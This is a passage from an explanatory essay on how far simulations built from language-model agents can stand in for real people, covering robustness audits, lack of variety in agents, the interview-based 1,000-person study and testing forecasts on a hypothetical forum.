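| 1 | A measurable pattern that the simulation reproduces | 20% of comments are hostile |
| 2 | A testable account of which parts cause the pattern | Agents retaliate, as real users are thought to do |
| 3 | Evidence for that account | Forum records suggest that real users retaliate |

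The researcher's simulated forum is at level 1. That is enough to show that language-model agents can produce such a forum, and perhaps to forecast the tone of a similar one under the same rules. But a researcher who tests a new rule is implicitly claiming to know what causes the hostility. A simulation can forecast hostility without reproducing its causes, in which case a new rule may not affect a real forum as it affects the simulated one.

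The prompt can also write the result into the simulation. If it tells agents to stay polite when a moderator is active, they will probably be more polite under stricter moderation. Zhao and colleagues accept such a prompt at level 1. A researcher who wants to explain human behaviour has to say whether the instruction represents something real, such as users' fear of a ban.

Any relevant evidence qualifies for Level 3, and the authors leave each field to decide how much is enough. They count experiments that remove one part of a simulation as evidence. Such an experiment shows what makes the agents hostile, but the researcher still needs human data to show that the same thing makes people hostile.

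Zhao and colleagues also found that papers often validate individual agents and then make claims about the group. Testing whether each agent remembers facts and stays in character is not enough to support those claims, because a group's behavior depends on how its members respond to one another. Errors in those responses can build up, as they did in the full simulations of *DEBATE*.

A simple model with unrealistic agents can also still explain something about groups. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, agents follow a simple rule about their neighbours and end up in separate neighbourhoods. The model is persuasive because anyone can follow the steps from the rule to the result. It is much harder to trace why a language model gave a particular reply.

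### The same persona as a paragraph or a list

A simulation's results may also depend on details that have no counterpart in the real world. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

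Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its own points. The researchers changed only the layout, writing the persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each condition 30 times. With GPT-5.2 playing both sides, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bulleted list than with the paragraph.

| Model | Largest reported gap in cooperation between layouts |
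|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 point |

A researcher who wrote the prompt in paragraphs could report that GPT-5.2 agents tend to cooperate, and one who wrote it as a list could report the opposite. Published studies already conflict on how cooperative models are. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which models forgave opponents who defected up to 30% of the time and another in which models never cooperated again after a betrayal. The studies used different models and prompts, and either difference could explain the conflict.

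Other changes mattered less. Changing the format of the game's history usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points. Describing the game in moral terms made agents cooperate more, but this changes the meaning as well as the wording, and people might respond to it too.

Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on regulating AI and measured the share of interactions between agents who agreed. Showing each agent ten posts instead of five raised this share from 54.2% to 56.8%. Changing how much agents remembered, or how often they were active, made no significant difference. Giving agents slightly more like-minded neighbours at the start raised the share from 46.2% to 54.2%, enough to turn a network of mostly mixed contact into a mild echo chamber.

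Real networks also differ in how like-minded neighbours are, so the researchers treat this last result as a limit on where the finding holds rather than a fault in the simulation. A bulleted list has no such counterpart on the forum, so a finding that changes with it is evidence about the software rather than about people.

In the proposed audit, researchers state their claim, list the design choices that could affect it and decide beforehand what result would count as the claim holding up. They then vary those choices, report what changed and label the claim robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. A study that only suggests hypotheses needs a light audit, an explanation of a social process needs a stronger one, and advice on policy needs the strongest.

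Audits require many runs. Testing three layouts with four models and 30 runs per combination takes 360 runs, and that covers only one design choice. Ye and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the choices most likely to affect the claim and reporting which ones remain untested.

Current studies fall well short of the testing needed to support claims about real people. Larooij and Törnberg wrote in April 2025 that most of the studies in their review relied on a single run and that none had tested its settings adequately. Wu and colleagues found some testing in 20 of 21 studies, but they counted studies that varied only one thing.

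A simulation can pass an audit and still be inaccurate. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave nearly the same result in every layout, but it could still cooperate far more or far less than people do. Varying the model helps only if the models don't all share the same error.

### Agents that resemble an average person

Many models share one error, a lack of variety. Wu and colleagues argue that language models tend to behave like an "average persona", because training rewards them for predicting common text and they learn rarer behaviour less well. In one experiment, GPT-4 and people each tried to guess two thirds of the average of everyone's guesses. GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people, including 33 and 50, but chose other numbers far less often than they did.

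Simulated agents can match real people on average and still get the group's behavior wrong. Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold models help to show why. Suppose that 100 forum users will each join an angry pile-on once a certain number of others have joined, and that their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The user with threshold 0 starts, which brings in the user with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 join. If 100 agents all have the average threshold of about 50, nobody starts, so the simulation would wrongly suggest that the forum doesn't need a rule against pile-ons.

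Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies, mostly from leading AI conferences. Fourteen compared their agents with people. All 14 compared average behaviour, but only nine compared how much behaviour varied, and seven of those nine found less variety among agents than among people. Nine of the 21 studies asked questions whose answers depend heavily on differences between people, such as how opinions polarise, but only four of these checked both average and variety.

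When the average is right but variety is low, they would still trust a broad pattern, such as a forum splitting into camps. They would be cautious about the size of the camps and would not draw conclusions from how one agent moved between them. When the average is wrong as well, they think researchers may learn little about real people from the simulation. By this standard, the forum researcher could perhaps report that the rule reduces hostility, but not that it does so by ten points.

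### Simulations that only raise questions

A simulation can be useful without predicting anything. Zhao and colleagues describe a project in which a university's emergency planners spent a year designing simulations with researchers. The planners doubted the predictions even when the agents behaved believably. But seeing agents make mistakes reminded them of things they had never written down, such as where an evacuation would need wheelchair ramps.

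*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to find hypotheses. Its agents play AI companies, funders and a regulator, while fixed rules govern the customers and the scoring. When test makers kept part of their scoring secret, test scores usually moved closer to customers' satisfaction, but on a few tests they moved further away. The researchers present this pattern as a possibility to investigate and describe the conditions under which it appeared.

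The forum owner could use a simulation in the same way. If some agents get around the rule by misspelling insults, the moderators can prepare for that without knowing how common it will be. But if no agent tries it, the owner can't conclude that no user will, particularly when the agents are as agreeable as many were in earlier tests.

### A thousand interviewed people

The best-known evidence that agents can stand in for people comes from a study of 1,052 US adults. Each participant talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

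In the study *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), researchers built each agent by giving a language model one person's interview and having it answer as that person. The paper's original version reported that agents matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. But the research team's Stanford HAI article, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, cautioned that such agents were not yet reliable.

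In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5 and added stricter tests. The last column shows each average divided by the 79.5% that people achieved when they repeated the survey.

| What the prediction uses | Survey answers matched | Relative to people's own retest |
|---|---|---|
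| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Person's demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Person's interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Person's interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

A figure like 85% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because predicting the most common answer for everyone already scores 75% on the same scale without distinguishing between people. Interviews still add a lot. They close half of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, and interviews combined with other survey answers close about two thirds.

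The extra information also made agents more individual. Agents given only demographics agreed with an agent that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time, and with the actual person 61% of the time. Agents given the interview and survey answers agreed with the agent that knew nothing 64% of the time, and with the actual person 73% of the time.

In the economic games, however, agents with interviews and survey answers predicted people's choices no better than agents with only demographics, and no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. What people say about themselves may reveal little about what they do when money is at stake. Similarly, how the forum's users behave when a stranger insults them may differ from what they would say in an interview.

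Statistics for the whole sample improved but remained distorted.

| | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between answers to different questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people (median) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The first row shows the lack of variety that Wu and colleagues describe. The problem is smaller when agents are given more information about the people they play, and it varies by model. GPT-4o showed little of it even when given only demographics.

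In the five experiments, the agents tended to show larger effects where people did. Their effect sizes correlated with the human ones at 0.92, although with only five experiments the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to nearly 1. But the agents' effects were far too large. The number of participants a study needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so someone who planned a study around an effect inflated 4.9 times would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed.

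After the first analyses but before the revisions, three of the paper's authors founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. The revised paper nevertheless reports the failures in detail. Park and colleagues write that their results do not establish that simulated answers can or should replace human ones.

Larooij and Törnberg left the study out of their review because its agents never talked to one another. The study shows that a model can predict much of what a person will say in a survey, but it did not test whether 1,052 such agents on a forum would argue, retaliate or leave as the people would.

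### Testing a forecast before the result is known

Replicating known experiments is a sensible first test, but it is open to data leakage. Wu and colleagues warn that a model may still recognise the scenario even if researchers remove names and dates from the prompt. A correct prediction made before anyone has collected the human data is stronger evidence.

The forum owner could first test the simulation on rules that the forum has already changed. The researcher would set up the simulation to match the forum before each change, without tuning it to what happened next, and compare the predicted effects with the real ones. Some of the changes should be ones that had no effect, and the predictions should be more accurate overall than a forecast of no effect, the reference that Shao and colleagues describe.

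Next, the researcher would simulate several new rules with different persona layouts and models, and write down the forecasts. The owner could then apply the most promising rule to a randomly chosen half of the forum's boards. Suppose the simulation forecast that the share of hostile comments would fall from 20% to 10%, but it actually fell to 18%. The forecast would have the right direction but overstate the effect fivefold, much as Park's agents overstated effects.

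Such a simulation could still help the owner choose which of twenty rules to try first, if its ranking proves right in several trials. It adds little if the owner has only one rule in mind and can easily test it on a few boards. It would be most valuable for changes that are hard to reverse, such as requiring real names, but past trials of milder rules provide the least evidence about those changes.
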